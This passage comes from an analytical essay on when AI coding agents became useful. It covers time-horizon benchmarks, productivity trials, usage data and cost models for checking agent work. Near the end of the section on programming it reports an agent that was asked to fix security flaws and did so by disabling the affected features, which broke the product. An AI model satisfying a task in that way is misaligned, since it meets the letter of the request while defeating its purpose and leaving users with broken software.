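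The average also hides large differences between kinds of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but 25% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model. If the two kinds of task are equally long, that gap corresponds to 4.3 doublings on GPT-5's curve, or about 15 months at the November pace. A researcher who mostly watches training runs and one who mostly writes inference code could reasonably disagree about whether agents are useful yet.

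Completion rates have risen most steeply on freelance work. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) measures how often, on real projects that clients had paid for, people judge an agent's work to be at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

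A sixteenfold rise in 13 months, from 2.5% to 41.3%, could reflect steady progress. With a constant hazard, it takes just over two doublings of the time horizon, which would be slower than METR's trend. With k = 0.6, it takes 3.4 doublings, or one every 3.8 months, which almost exactly matches the trend. With GPT-5's slope, it takes nearly six, which would be much faster. The curves differ most at very low completion rates, so a starting point of 2.5% is a poor guide to how much agents had to improve. The gap between 21% and 41% is easier to interpret, because under a constant hazard, halving the fatal error rate would more than close it.

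Other tests of real work give far lower results. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. Kinniment and colleagues asked models to design new evaluations for METR. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful and that models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Grades on the evaluation-design task still rose over the year, although a count of usable designs would have stayed at zero. According to Faisal, Opus 5.5 was graded "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar".

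### Why are 80% horizons at work so short?

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) criticizes the time-horizon charts by comparing them with data from inside OpenAI and Google. For models that METR has not tested, he estimates horizons by extrapolating from the usual relationship between Epoch's index and METR's horizons. At 80% success, his estimated horizons are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed for its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal gives the observed horizons as about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 at OpenAI.

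Naam also reports ratios of 133 and 177, but these compare the two companies' agents with the best model anywhere on 1 September 2026, for which he extrapolates an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. The smaller ratios compare like with like. He also says that OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied, and he blames the way people build benchmarks, since tasks that a program can grade are usually tidy.

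He lists three objections to his argument. Epoch's index may be the wrong way to link models to horizons. Anthropic, which has published no comparable data, may be far ahead of the other two. Some of the tasks that staff delegate may be impossible.

Impossible tasks could matter a great deal at 80%. If 10% of delegated tasks cannot succeed, because the data do not exist or the idea does not work, an agent must complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. With GPT-5's slope, the effect on measured horizons would be:

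| Share of tasks that are impossible | 80% horizon shortens by a factor of | 50% horizon shortens by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 15% | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| 20% | no 80% horizon at any length | 1.9 |

Impossible tasks barely affect the 50% horizon, so it can be used to test whether they explain Naam's 33-fold gap. OpenAI's 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours implies a 50% horizon of roughly 2 hours and 20 minutes for delegated research. METR's tasks give about 40 hours for a leading model, 17 times as long. Impossible tasks can therefore account for only a small part of the gap, perhaps a factor of two. Untidy tasks and stricter judges are the most likely causes of the rest. The comparison is crude because OpenAI's staff may not have used the same model throughout, but the remaining gap is too wide for that to explain.

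Naam's claim about slow growth is weaker than his claim about the level, because staff choose which tasks to delegate, and their choices change as agents improve. A researcher who delegates tasks that seem to have an even chance of success will see a completion rate of about 50% every year, however good the agents become. In a September report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI wrote that its agents were taking on increasingly complex tasks and succeeding at them more often. If the tasks within each band of length also got harder, the rise from 23% to 46% understates the improvement. Delegation can also bias the figures upward, if people learn what agents are bad at and stop asking them to do it. METR avoids both problems by keeping a fixed set of tasks, but its tasks resemble ordinary work less. OpenAI could build a set that is both fixed and realistic by saving a sample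 of the tasks its staff delegated in March and giving it to every later model.

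## Was the shift to useful coding agents sudden?

For many programmers, the shift took only a few weeks, around November and December 2025. Model tests and usage records show steady growth over the same months, without a sudden jump. The programmers' experience and the data can both be right, because someone can drop an old way of working in a month even if the agent improved only a little in that month. Most accounts of the shift concern two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

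### What programmers said had changed

In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI and led AI at Tesla, said of agents that "they just don't work". He was speaking to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in an interview published as *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, and was explaining why nobody would yet give agents the job of an employee or intern. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI tools, remarked at the time that he preferred a different definition of an agent.

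In the same interview, Karpathy called Claude and Codex extremely impressive and said he used them daily. But he found them "not net useful" for nanochat, an unusual program of about 8,000 lines that he had just written to show how to build a chatbot. The models kept pushing him towards a standard component he had deliberately left out. They did well on routine code, though, and helped him rewrite one part in Rust, a language he knew less well. He could check the Rust code against tests and a working Python version. So agents were already worth using for some of his work in October.

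By January 2026, Karpathy said he had gone from writing about 80% of his code by hand and 20% with agents in November to the reverse in December, as The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* reports. He thought agents had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence". They still made wrong assumptions without checking them and wrote 1,000 lines where 100 would do, so he advised people with important code to "watch them like a hawk". The main benefit for him was being able to take on projects he would otherwise have skipped.

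The two statements concern different thresholds, although The Decoder presents them as a complete change of mind. An agent that needs constant watching can be well worth using even if it can't replace an employee.

Karpathy made his strongest claim in February, when he wrote that "coding agents basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (quoted in Willison, 2026). He allowed for "a number of asterisks" and attributed the change to the models' higher quality, coherence over long tasks and tenacity. His example was a dashboard for analysing video, which an agent built in 30 minutes from a description in plain English. He estimated that it would have taken him a weekend three months earlier (The Decoder, *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*).

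Others agreed on the date but disagreed on the cause. On 4 January, Willison wrote that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 had become "incrementally better in a way that tips across an invisible capability line". Max Woolf, who had been sceptical of coding agents, instead described a leap. In a passage Willison quoted, he called Opus 4.5 "an order of magnitude better" than models only months older. *November Inflection* (2026), an essay by a programmer with almost four decades of experience who stopped writing code by hand in late 2025, attributes the change to both Opus 4.5 and the Claude Code software.

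The most striking anecdotes are somewhat less impressive in context. Jaana Dogan, a principal engineer at Google, said that Claude Code had produced in an hour what her team built over the previous year. She added that Claude Code's version was a toy, and that her team had been slow partly because people disagreed about what to build.

### A trial in which AI slowed developers down

People can be badly wrong about how much AI helps them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) showed this in a randomised trial for METR between February and June 2025. The trial recruited 16 developers, who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average, and paid them $150 an hour. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, which took about two hours each. A simulated coin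 flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to reduce the time by 24%, and after the study they believed it had reduced it by about 20%. Outside experts were even less accurate. Machine-learning researchers predicted a 38% reduction and economists predicted 39%.

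The developers were always free to ignore the AI, so anyone with an accurate sense of its value should have lost almost no time. Yet screen recordings show that they used it on about five in six of the tasks where it was allowed. They accepted fewer than 44% of its outputs, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. Becker and colleagues also blame the setting, because the projects averaged more than a million lines of code and the slowdown was larger on tasks that the developers knew well. The researchers warn against applying the result to small new projects or unfamiliar code.

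In preliminary tests on some of the same projects, autonomous agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet often got the core of a change right but left out documentation, tests or formatting that the project required. Their work would have earned a good partial score, but no maintainer could have accepted it without further changes.

The developers in the trial used AI while it was still slowing them down. Developers may therefore start using an agent before it passes the reliability threshold, so we can't determine from a surge in use alone when agents became useful.

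### Developers who would not work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) published the results in February and called them unreliable.

| Trial | Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, original developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
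| From August 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The main problem was that developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks because they did not want to do them without it. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier.

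Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI saves 60% of the time on three of them and none on the rest. The saving across all ten is 18%. If the developer keeps two of those three out of the trial, the trial finds a saving of only 7.5%.

Task times were also hard to measure, because some developers ran several agents at once or worked on something else while an agent was busy. In METR's repeat of the study, 57 people completed more than 800 tasks, so The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* overstates the problem when it reports that METR could not repeat it. But METR considers the results only very weak evidence about the size of the speedup.

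They are better evidence that something changed. If the two figures for the original developers are independent estimates with 95% intervals, the change from +19% to −18% is about 2.3 standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance alone. The bias from withheld tasks probably makes the improvement look smaller than it was. But the new developers' measured gain was close to zero, even though their projects were more varied and included smaller and newer ones where the work should have been easier for AI.

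The refusals are weaker evidence than they seem, because developers also felt faster with AI in early 2025, when it was slowing them down. METR also gives only one estimate for the whole second trial, so we can't tell from it whether the benefit arrived in November or built up from August.

### Longer runs without a step

Usage records can date the change more precisely. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. This growth was smooth across model releases, including Opus 4.5 in late November. The figures are seven-day averages, which would spread a sudden jump over a week but not hide it.

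Anthropic reasons that if longer runs came purely from better models, run length should have jumped at each release. The lack of such jumps rules out the idea that everyone immediately trusts a new model with much more work. It is weaker evidence against a jump in the models' abilities, since people may take weeks to try a new model on harder work. A better model can also finish the same job sooner, which shortens runs.

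The measure also covers only one run in a thousand. The median run stayed at about 45 seconds throughout, and nearly every percentile below the 99th barely changed. An influx of beginners may have masked longer runs by experienced users. After mid-January the longest runs became somewhat shorter. Anthropic attributes this partly to a doubling of the number of users and partly to people returning from holiday projects to narrower tasks at work.

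Trust grew gradually with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 did so in over 40%. The more experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. They seem to have stopped approving every action and started watching for trouble instead. But the rise in trust doesn't reflect learning alone, because the models had improved by the time people reached their 750th session, and people who distrusted the agent may have quit long before then.

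Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Steady progress can double a success rate within a few months on the steep part of the completion curve, so this doubling doesn't necessarily reflect a sudden jump in capability.

### Agents inside the laboratories

Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had early access to the models and strong encouragement to use them, so their habits show how the change spread when there were few barriers. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compared how much text, measured in tokens, OpenAI's employees generated with Codex and with ChatGPT. Engineers moved to Codex gradually, and by December 2025 the average engineer used it to generate more than half of their text, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming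 work* (2026). For lawyers and recruiters, Codex's share was still near zero in January, but it reached about 20% by early April and 75% within another month.

According to Andy Jones, who works at Anthropic, Claude began answering some of his new colleagues' questions in December 2024, and six months later 80% of the questions they used to ask him had disappeared. At OpenAI, posts in one of the main technical support channels similarly declined in 2026, and one team stopped holding office hours.

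Together these records give a rough order in which different kinds of work moved to AI:

| Work | When it moved |
|---|---|
| New colleagues' questions at Anthropic | December 2024 to mid-2025 |
| Engineering at OpenAI | gradually, past half by December 2025 |
| Legal work and recruiting at OpenAI | mostly in April 2026 |
| Engineering at other organisations | 27% of the average engineer's tokens by June 2026 |
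| Legal work at other organisations | 2% of the average user's tokens by June 2026 |

Shares of tokens exaggerate how abrupt these changes were, because an agent produces far more text per task than a chatbot does per answer. Suppose a task for an agent takes 50 times as many tokens as a question to ChatGPT. A lawyer who gives the agent one request in 200 would then generate 20% of their tokens with it, and a lawyer who gives it one in 18 would generate 75%. The steep rise in the agent's share of lawyers' tokens in April may therefore reflect a modest shift in what they asked for.

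Heavy use is also a poor measure of useful work. The Next Web points out that all these figures come from the company selling the product. It reports that Amazon dropped an internal leaderboard of token use and that Uber spent its AI budget in four months.

Usage data also fit poorly with the turning point that programmers remember in December, because most of the growth came later. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its median researcher had used coding agents only modestly at the start of the year. By mid-August, that researcher was using more than $600 worth of computing a day, and agents were running for 3.1 working days for every day of human work. Anthropic found that, across GitHub, the share of projects with signs of coding agents more than doubled after late 2025.

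### Four explanations

Agents might have crossed a threshold while improving steadily, or the models might have made a real jump. The software around the models might have got better, or people might have learned to use agents and copied one another. Each would produce a different pattern across kinds of work:

| Main cause | Expected timing |
|---|---|
| Threshold on a steady ramp | Different work changes at different times, with no break in test results |
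| Real jump in the models | Many kinds of work change soon after one release, and test results break from trend |
| Better surrounding software | Work changes when the software arrives, even for people using older models |
| Learning and copying | Change spreads from group to group, even where everyone has the same model |

The case for a real jump is the weakest of the four. METR found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November, was in line with its trend, and according to AI Engineer, METR's Joel Becker called the trend up to that model surprisingly steady. Opus 4.5's time horizon was about 1.5 times that of GPT-5, released three and a half months earlier. At the trend's usual pace, it would have been nearly 1.8 times as long. If Woolf's "order of magnitude" meant tasks ten times as long, Opus 4.5 would have needed a horizon of about 36 hours, three times the top of METR's uncertainty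 range.

A smaller jump could still fall within that range, and METR's tidy tasks may not test qualities that matter to programmers, such as following an existing project's style. But tenacity and coherence over long tasks, two of the improvements Karpathy named, should have shown up in METR's results. OpenAI's lawyers also had access to the same new models as its engineers in December, but hardly used agents for months afterwards.

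Better software explains little of the change in coding. METR tested GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 in Codex and Claude Code and found no large difference from its own simpler software. Codex had also been available since April 2025. But METR's agents worked alone, while programmers steer and correct an agent as it works. Software that makes steering easier could help programmers without improving METR's results. In *The 80% Problem in Agentic Coding*, Addy Osmani (writing as addyo) credits better specifications and workflows as well as better models. The software probably mattered more to people who don't program, since Codex began as a command-line tool and OpenAI later added desktop apps and features for office work.

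Learning and copying explain the later part of the spread well. The lawyers' rapid change coincided with a company-wide drive that included training sessions. Johnston and colleagues argue that if only the model mattered, people with access to the same model would use agents to a similar extent everywhere. In June, 17% of active users at organisations outside OpenAI had used Codex in the previous four weeks, up from just above zero in August 2025 (Axios, *AI agents are here for real this time*, 2026). Nearly everyone at OpenAI had used it. Part of that gap may come from higher thresholds elsewhere. For example, a bank with old code and strict security rules needs a more reliable agent before it gains anything.

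Karpathy compared agents to a "powerful alien tool" with "no manual", in a post quoted by Code with Andrea (2026). But copying the best-known posts cannot have started the shift, because the average engineer at OpenAI had moved more than half of their use to Codex before those posts appeared. Practice alone wasn't enough in early 2025 either, when Becker and colleagues saw no clear improvement over developers' first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor.

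Steady improvement crossing a threshold of usefulness fits the order of events best. Answering colleagues' questions came first, then code, which a programmer can test, and then legal work and recruiting, while measured ability stayed on trend. But this explanation doesn't easily account for how quickly individuals switched. Suppose Karpathy's tasks ranged from five minutes to eight hours of human work, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, and he gave agents every task below a certain length. A model with a horizon 1.5 times as long would have let him hand over about another 9% of his tasks. He reported a change of 60 percentage points, which would have needed a 15-fold increase in the horizon, or about 17 months of progress.

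The difference probably arises because programmers choose a general way of working rather than deciding task by task. Typing code with autocomplete and supervising agents are different routines, and switching between them is awkward. Once agents can handle enough of the work, it makes sense to give them nearly all of it, including tasks they could have done months earlier. Anthropic's researchers found signs of this unused capability, since the models seemed able to work more independently than people allowed.

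Coding agents most likely crossed a threshold of usefulness in late 2025, and people's habits made the shift sharper. Steady improvement determined roughly when agents became worth reorganising work around. People then reorganised quickly, and training and the example of earlier adopters sped up later groups. The evidence is only moderately strong, because no one ran the same everyday tasks with both the summer and November models, which would separate the effect of better models from that of changed routines.

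### Programmers and work that did not switch

Some programmers remember no turning point. One described going from pasting code into ChatGPT to prompting inside an editor and then to using agents, until they noticed that they barely wrote code by hand any more. We would expect this if the programmer's tasks crossed their thresholds a few at a time.

Stories about other people may also have made the change seem more widespread than it was. Willison knew many people who had returned to programming thanks to AI, and the same story circulated widely about the November models. In *Coding agents ARE the new software*, Anand (2026) looked for such people among about 1,700 GitHub developers and found ten. His check would miss anyone who resumed coding in private, but it suggests that the change mostly affected people who were already programming.

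Osmani suspects that the reversal Karpathy described applies more to new and personal projects than to old code. The difference matters because programmers who write about their experiments often choose new projects, while much paid work is changing existing software. Even at OpenAI, people stepped in at least once during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour research tasks that agents completed successfully.

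The shift had hardly begun outside software when Anthropic did its study. Programming accounted for nearly half of the actions agents took through its developer service, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Anthropic suggests that trust may grow more slowly in law, medicine and finance, where checking an answer can take as much expertise as producing it.

Better models have not removed the need to check their work in programming either. In late 2026 Willison quoted a team that had asked GPT-6 Astra to fix the problems found in a security review of its product. The agent did so by switching off the insecure features, and everything stopped working.

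## What success rate makes an agent worth using?

How often an agent must succeed depends on what the task costs a person, what it costs to run and check an attempt, and what happens if a failure slips through. Let H be the cost of having a person do the task, A the cost of one attempt by the agent, V the cost of checking the result and s the completion rate. If the check catches every failure and a person then redoes the task, delegating costs on average

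A + V + (1 − s) × H

This is less than H when

s > (A + V) / H

Suppose a task costs $200 to do by hand, an agent's attempt costs $5 and checking the result costs $45. Delegating then saves money on average if the agent succeeds more than 25% of the time (50/200). By the same calculation, the developer's 70% threshold for the sales-tax bug, which takes an hour to fix by hand, implies that an attempt and its review together cost as much as 42 minutes of the developer's time.

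Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) estimated these costs for 220 tasks in *GDPval*, a test that OpenAI built from real work in 44 occupations. On average, an expert's work cost $361 and a review cost $86, so a model had to succeed about 24% of the time to break even. Graders preferred GPT-4o's output to the expert's on 12.5% of tasks, so using it would have added about $41 to the cost of each task. The newer o4-mini, at 29.1%, would have saved about $19 per task, and GPT-5, at 39%, about $54. These models are now old, but their results fall on both sides of the threshold. The calculation is strict because it counts every output that graders did not prefer as a failure. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's losing outputs, they most often called them acceptable but weaker.

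The formula also assumes that a failed attempt is worthless. If a person can repair it at a cost of R, the threshold becomes 1 − (H − A − V)/R. In the $200 example, a repair cost of $150 lowers the threshold to zero, so the agent is worth using even if it never gets the task completely right. If the failed attempt raises R to $250, the threshold rises to 40%. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates that GPT-5 could have made the GDPval experts anywhere from 1.12 to 3.56 times as fast, depending on how much of a failed draft they could reuse. Even a perfect, instant model could not make them more than 3.7 times as fast, because review takes 27% of the expert's time.

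### When nobody checks

Once an agent rarely fails, paying $45 for every check starts to look wasteful. Let L be the full cost of a failure that nobody catches, including the cost of putting it right later. Without checks, delegating costs A + (1 − s) × L. Skipping the check saves V on every task but costs an extra L − H on every failure, so it pays when

1 − s < V / (L − H)

If L is $2,000, the failure rate has to be below 45/1,800, or 2.5%. The average cost per task is then:

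| Completion rate | By hand | Agent with checking | Agent without checking | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $200 | $230 | $1,805 | By hand |
| 25% | $200 | $200 | $1,505 | By hand or with checking |
| 50% | $200 | $150 | $1,005 | With checking |
| 90% | $200 | $70 | $205 | With checking |
| 95% | $200 | $60 | $105 | With checking |
| 97.5% | $200 | $55 | $55 | With or without checking |
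| 99% | $200 | $52 | $25 | Without checking |

At a 95% success rate, using the agent unchecked cuts a firm's costs from $200 to $105. A firm that compares this only with its old way of working could easily miss that checking the agent's work would cut costs to $60.

Raising an agent's success rate on a 50-step task from 25% to 97.5% requires cutting its error rate per step about 54-fold. At the pace METR measured in November 2026, this would take about 21 months with a constant hazard, or about 30 months if success varies with task length as it did for GPT-5.

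The user also has to know that the agent has reached 97.5%. Lijo notes that to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below q, a user needs to check about 3/q results in a row without finding a failure. For a failure rate of 2.5%, that means 119 tasks. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time has only a 30% chance of passing all 119, so users will often keep checking an agent that no longer needs it.

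### The choice jumps, but the saving does not

The best choice switches from delegating none of these tasks at a completion rate of 24% to delegating all of them at 26%, but at 26% the agent saves only $2 per task. The saving then grows by $2 for each percentage point up to 97.5%, and by $20 per point after that, because each avoided failure then saves $2,000 instead of $200. The last 2.5 points account for $50 of the $195 that a perfect agent would save per task.

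In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) explain that the best share of work to delegate is either zero or 100%, because the benefit is proportional to the share delegated. When they add a cost that grows faster than that share, delegating only part of the work can become best, and the switch from none to all is more gradual. Such a cost might arise if supervising a tenth agent is harder than supervising the first.

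Lijo tested when an AI reviewer would choose to check financial briefs for wrong figures. Lijo told the reviewer to count a full check as 27 minutes lost and a missed error as 600, so checking was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong. When told that 2% were wrong, the reviewer checked nothing in three-quarters of cases. At 10% and above, it always checked every line. Since the instructions included the time values, this mainly shows that the reviewer did the arithmetic. People with only a vague idea of these values would probably switch less sharply between skipping checks and checking everything.

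The saving is continuous only if the person who decides also bears all the costs. Suppose an employee bears only $500 of the $2,000 damage from an uncaught failure. By the formula for skipping checks, the employee does best to stop checking once the agent succeeds 85% of the time. A slight improvement in the agent then leaves the firm worse off, because the total cost per task jumps from $80 to $305, more than the $200 it cost by hand. Huang and colleagues find the same effect in their model, where a more capable AI can lower the quality of work from people who are bad at spotting its errors.

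### Cheap checks bring agents in early

The table shows how the thresholds change with the cost of a check or of an uncaught failure. The task still costs $200 by hand, and each attempt by the agent still costs $5.

| Cost of a check | Agent with checking beats a person above | Unchecked is best above, if L = $500 | If L = $2,000 | If L = $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 5% | 98.3% | 99.7% | 99.97% |
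| $45 | 25% | 85% | 97.5% | 99.8% |
| $120 | 62.5% | 61% | 93.3% | 99.4% |

With cheaper checks, people can start using an agent earlier, and checking its work stays worthwhile for longer. If checks are expensive and failures are fairly harmless, as with a $120 check and a $500 failure, checking is never worthwhile, and the user should go straight from working by hand to using the agent unchecked.

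Programmers often have automatic tests already, and running them costs almost nothing. Lowering the cost of a check from $120 to $5 lowers the threshold from 62.5% to 5%. At the November 2026 pace, agents would reach the lower threshold 10 to 22 months sooner, depending on how success falls with task length. A field with cheap checks can therefore adopt agents a year or more before another field where they are equally capable. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) similarly attributes the early success of chatbots and image generators to how easily people can judge their output. Cheaper computing hardly matters in this example, since even free attempts would lower the threshold only from 25% to 22.5%.

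A cheap check is much less useful if it misses failures. If it catches a share c of them, the threshold for using the agent with checking becomes

s > 1 − (H − A − V) / (c × H + (1 − c) × L)

With L at $2,000, the threshold is 25% if a $45 check catches every failure and 61% if it misses one in ten. A $5 check that also misses one in ten gives a threshold of 50%, still twice that of the perfect $45 check. Software tests can miss anything their author didn't think of, so a field with many tests doesn't necessarily have a low threshold.

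People can also vary how thoroughly they check. In Lijo's model, each extra minute of checking has the same chance of revealing an error that is still there. Someone who knows the agent's error rate checks just enough to bring the share of finished work that contains an error down to a fixed level, which doesn't depend on how good the agent is. A better agent needs less checking to reach that level, so it makes the work faster but no more accurate, until it is good enough that the person doesn't check at all.

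### Trying again

After a failed attempt, the user faces the original choice again. If every attempt has the same chance of success, trying again is worthwhile only if that chance is above the same threshold, (A + V)/H. Retries therefore don't make a poor agent worth using, but they increase the saving from a good one. At a completion rate of 50%, the average cost is $150 if a person takes over after one failure, and (A + V)/s, or $100, if the user retries until the agent succeeds. In the GDPval estimates, unlimited retries raise GPT-5's speed advantage from 1.12 to 1.39. With GPT-4o, they would make the expert take more than twice as long as working alone.

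In practice, a failure is usually evidence that the task is hard for the agent. The agent in the earlier example always succeeds on a third of tasks, always fails on another third and has an even chance on the rest. After it fails once, a second attempt has only a one in six chance of success. That attempt costs $50 and saves $33 on average, so the person should take over, even though the agent's overall completion rate of 50% seems high enough to justify retries.

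Retries also depend on a check that can recognise success. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, argues that extra computing helps only if a check can show that the result became more correct. Suppose an agent succeeds 10% of the time and its tests wrongly pass 5% of bad solutions. If the user retries until a solution passes, 31% of the accepted solutions will be wrong. If the agent succeeds half the time, about 5% will be wrong.

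### What longer tasks cost

In 2026, back-of-envelope models of agent costs applied this reasoning to longer tasks. In a simple version, the costs of the person, the agent and the check all grow in proportion to the length of the task, and an attempt plus its check costs a quarter of what the person does. If the user retries until the agent succeeds, the cost relative to the person is 0.25/s:

| Task length, in 50% time horizons | Cost relative to a person, constant hazard | Cost relative to a person, Weibull curve with k = 0.6 |
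|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 64 | 2.8 |

With a constant hazard, the longest task worth delegating is

time horizon × log₂(H / (A + V))

which is two horizons here. Halving the combined cost of an attempt and its check extends this to three horizons, while doubling the horizon doubles it. A longer horizon therefore does more than cheaper computing, especially if a person's checking time makes up most of the cost.

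The very high costs on long tasks arise only if the user keeps retrying until the agent succeeds. A user who lets a person take over after one failed attempt never pays more than 1.25 times the cost of the person alone. The Weibull column is too optimistic because it describes a mixture of easy and hard tasks, for which the average completion rate is a poor guide to the number of retries needed. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time on half of the tasks and 10% on the other half, its average of 50% suggests two attempts per success, but the true average is 5.6 because the hard tasks need ten attempts on average.

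### One weak step can spoil the product

Economists had a theory of work made up of fragile steps long before AI agents. The space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components, was lost because its O-rings, a type of seal, malfunctioned in the cold. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, used the accident to introduce a model in which a product needs n tasks, each done by one worker. Leaving out capital, the expected output is

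n × B × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

where B is the output per worker if everyone works perfectly, and each q is the share of the product's value that survives that worker's task. This is Lusser's product of reliabilities with a price attached.

A worker's reliability is worth more when the other workers are reliable too. Suppose a $10,000 product requires ten tasks to all succeed, and a firm replaces one 99% reliable worker with a 90% reliable agent. If the other nine workers are also 99% reliable, the firm loses an average of $822 per product. If they are 80% reliable, it loses only $121, because most of the products would have failed anyway. Firms with the highest standards may therefore be right to adopt agents later than others.

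Kremer also considers work done in sequence, where a late mistake ruins all the earlier work. The best workers then belong at the end, as when Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure before he did the face and hands. By the same logic, agents should do the early drafts and people the final steps. Kremer assumes that several poor workers cannot replace one good worker, but agents can sometimes make up for poor reliability by voting or retrying, as in the Towers of Hanoi experiment, if someone can check each step with little effort.

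*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to AI. In its model, a firm can give AI several consecutive steps and have a person check only the last result. If the result fails the check, the AI repeats the whole chain. The expected human time is therefore the time for one check divided by the product of the steps' success rates.

Whether AI should do a step can depend more on the steps around it than on how well AI does that step. In one of their examples, a step takes a person 6 minutes (their model leaves the unit of time open). AI succeeds at it only 30% of the time, and each attempt takes 3.5 minutes to check, or 11.7 minutes per success. Considered alone, the step takes less human time if the person does it. But AI does the steps before and after it well. Letting AI do all three with a single check takes 15.6 minutes of human time, compared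 with 35.4 when each step is assigned separately to whichever option takes less human time.

This can turn smooth progress into abrupt reorganisation. Take four equal steps that cost 8 minutes each by hand and 6 minutes to check:

- Below a success rate of 61% per step, the person should do everything.
- From 61% to 71%, AI should do the steps in two pairs, with a check after each pair.
- Above 71%, AI should do all four with one check at the end.

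No step would be worth delegating on its own until AI's success rate reached 75%. At each switch the old and new arrangements cost the same, so again the way of working changes abruptly while the saving changes gradually. In the business processes Demirer and colleagues studied, AI tends to do neighbouring steps more often than would be expected by chance, which fits the model.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that automating one task gives a person more time for the others. Suppose a person who splits the day between two tasks does each at 80% quality, but could do either one at 95% with the whole day. Splitting the day yields a product with 64% of its full value (80% × 80%). A machine that takes over one task improves on this if its quality exceeds 67%, which is lower than the 80% the person managed. Gans and Goldfarb find that it may be necessary to automate several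 tasks at once, even when machine quality improves smoothly. This may help explain why programmers changed their whole routine at once in late 2025.

### Many thresholds make a gradual change

As with horses on American farms, sharp switches by individual users can add up to a gradual change across an industry. In the model of Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, tasks differ in what they cost to do with AI, including retries and review, and firms automate each one as soon as it becomes cheaper. The automated share at any time is simply the share of tasks whose threshold AI has passed. The sales-tax example shows how much the spread matters:

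| Year | Completion rate | Share delegated if every threshold is 70% | Share delegated if thresholds are spread evenly from 20% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 36% | 0% | 23% |
| 3 | 61% | 0% | 58% |
| 4 | 78% | 100% | 83% |
| 5 | 88% | 100% | 97% |

Differences in task length can spread adoption out much further. If every user required a 70% success rate but tasks ranged from 5 to 5,000 steps, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, each halving of the error rate per step would make agents worth using for only about another tenth of the tasks.

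Thresholds bunch when many users depend on the same decision or tool. An employer may approve an agent for all staff on one day, or a widely used platform may add automatic checks that lower everyone's threshold at once. Gans (2026) similarly finds in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* that standardised interfaces can reorganise work abruptly, while smooth technical change gradually shifts the boundaries between jobs.

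Bunching can also make the change more disruptive. In a simulation by Esposito and Zhang, a gain in AI efficiency cuts paid working hours by 4.6% if it arrives at once, but by only a quarter of a percent if it is spread over seven years.

### Self-driving cars and the cost of each nine

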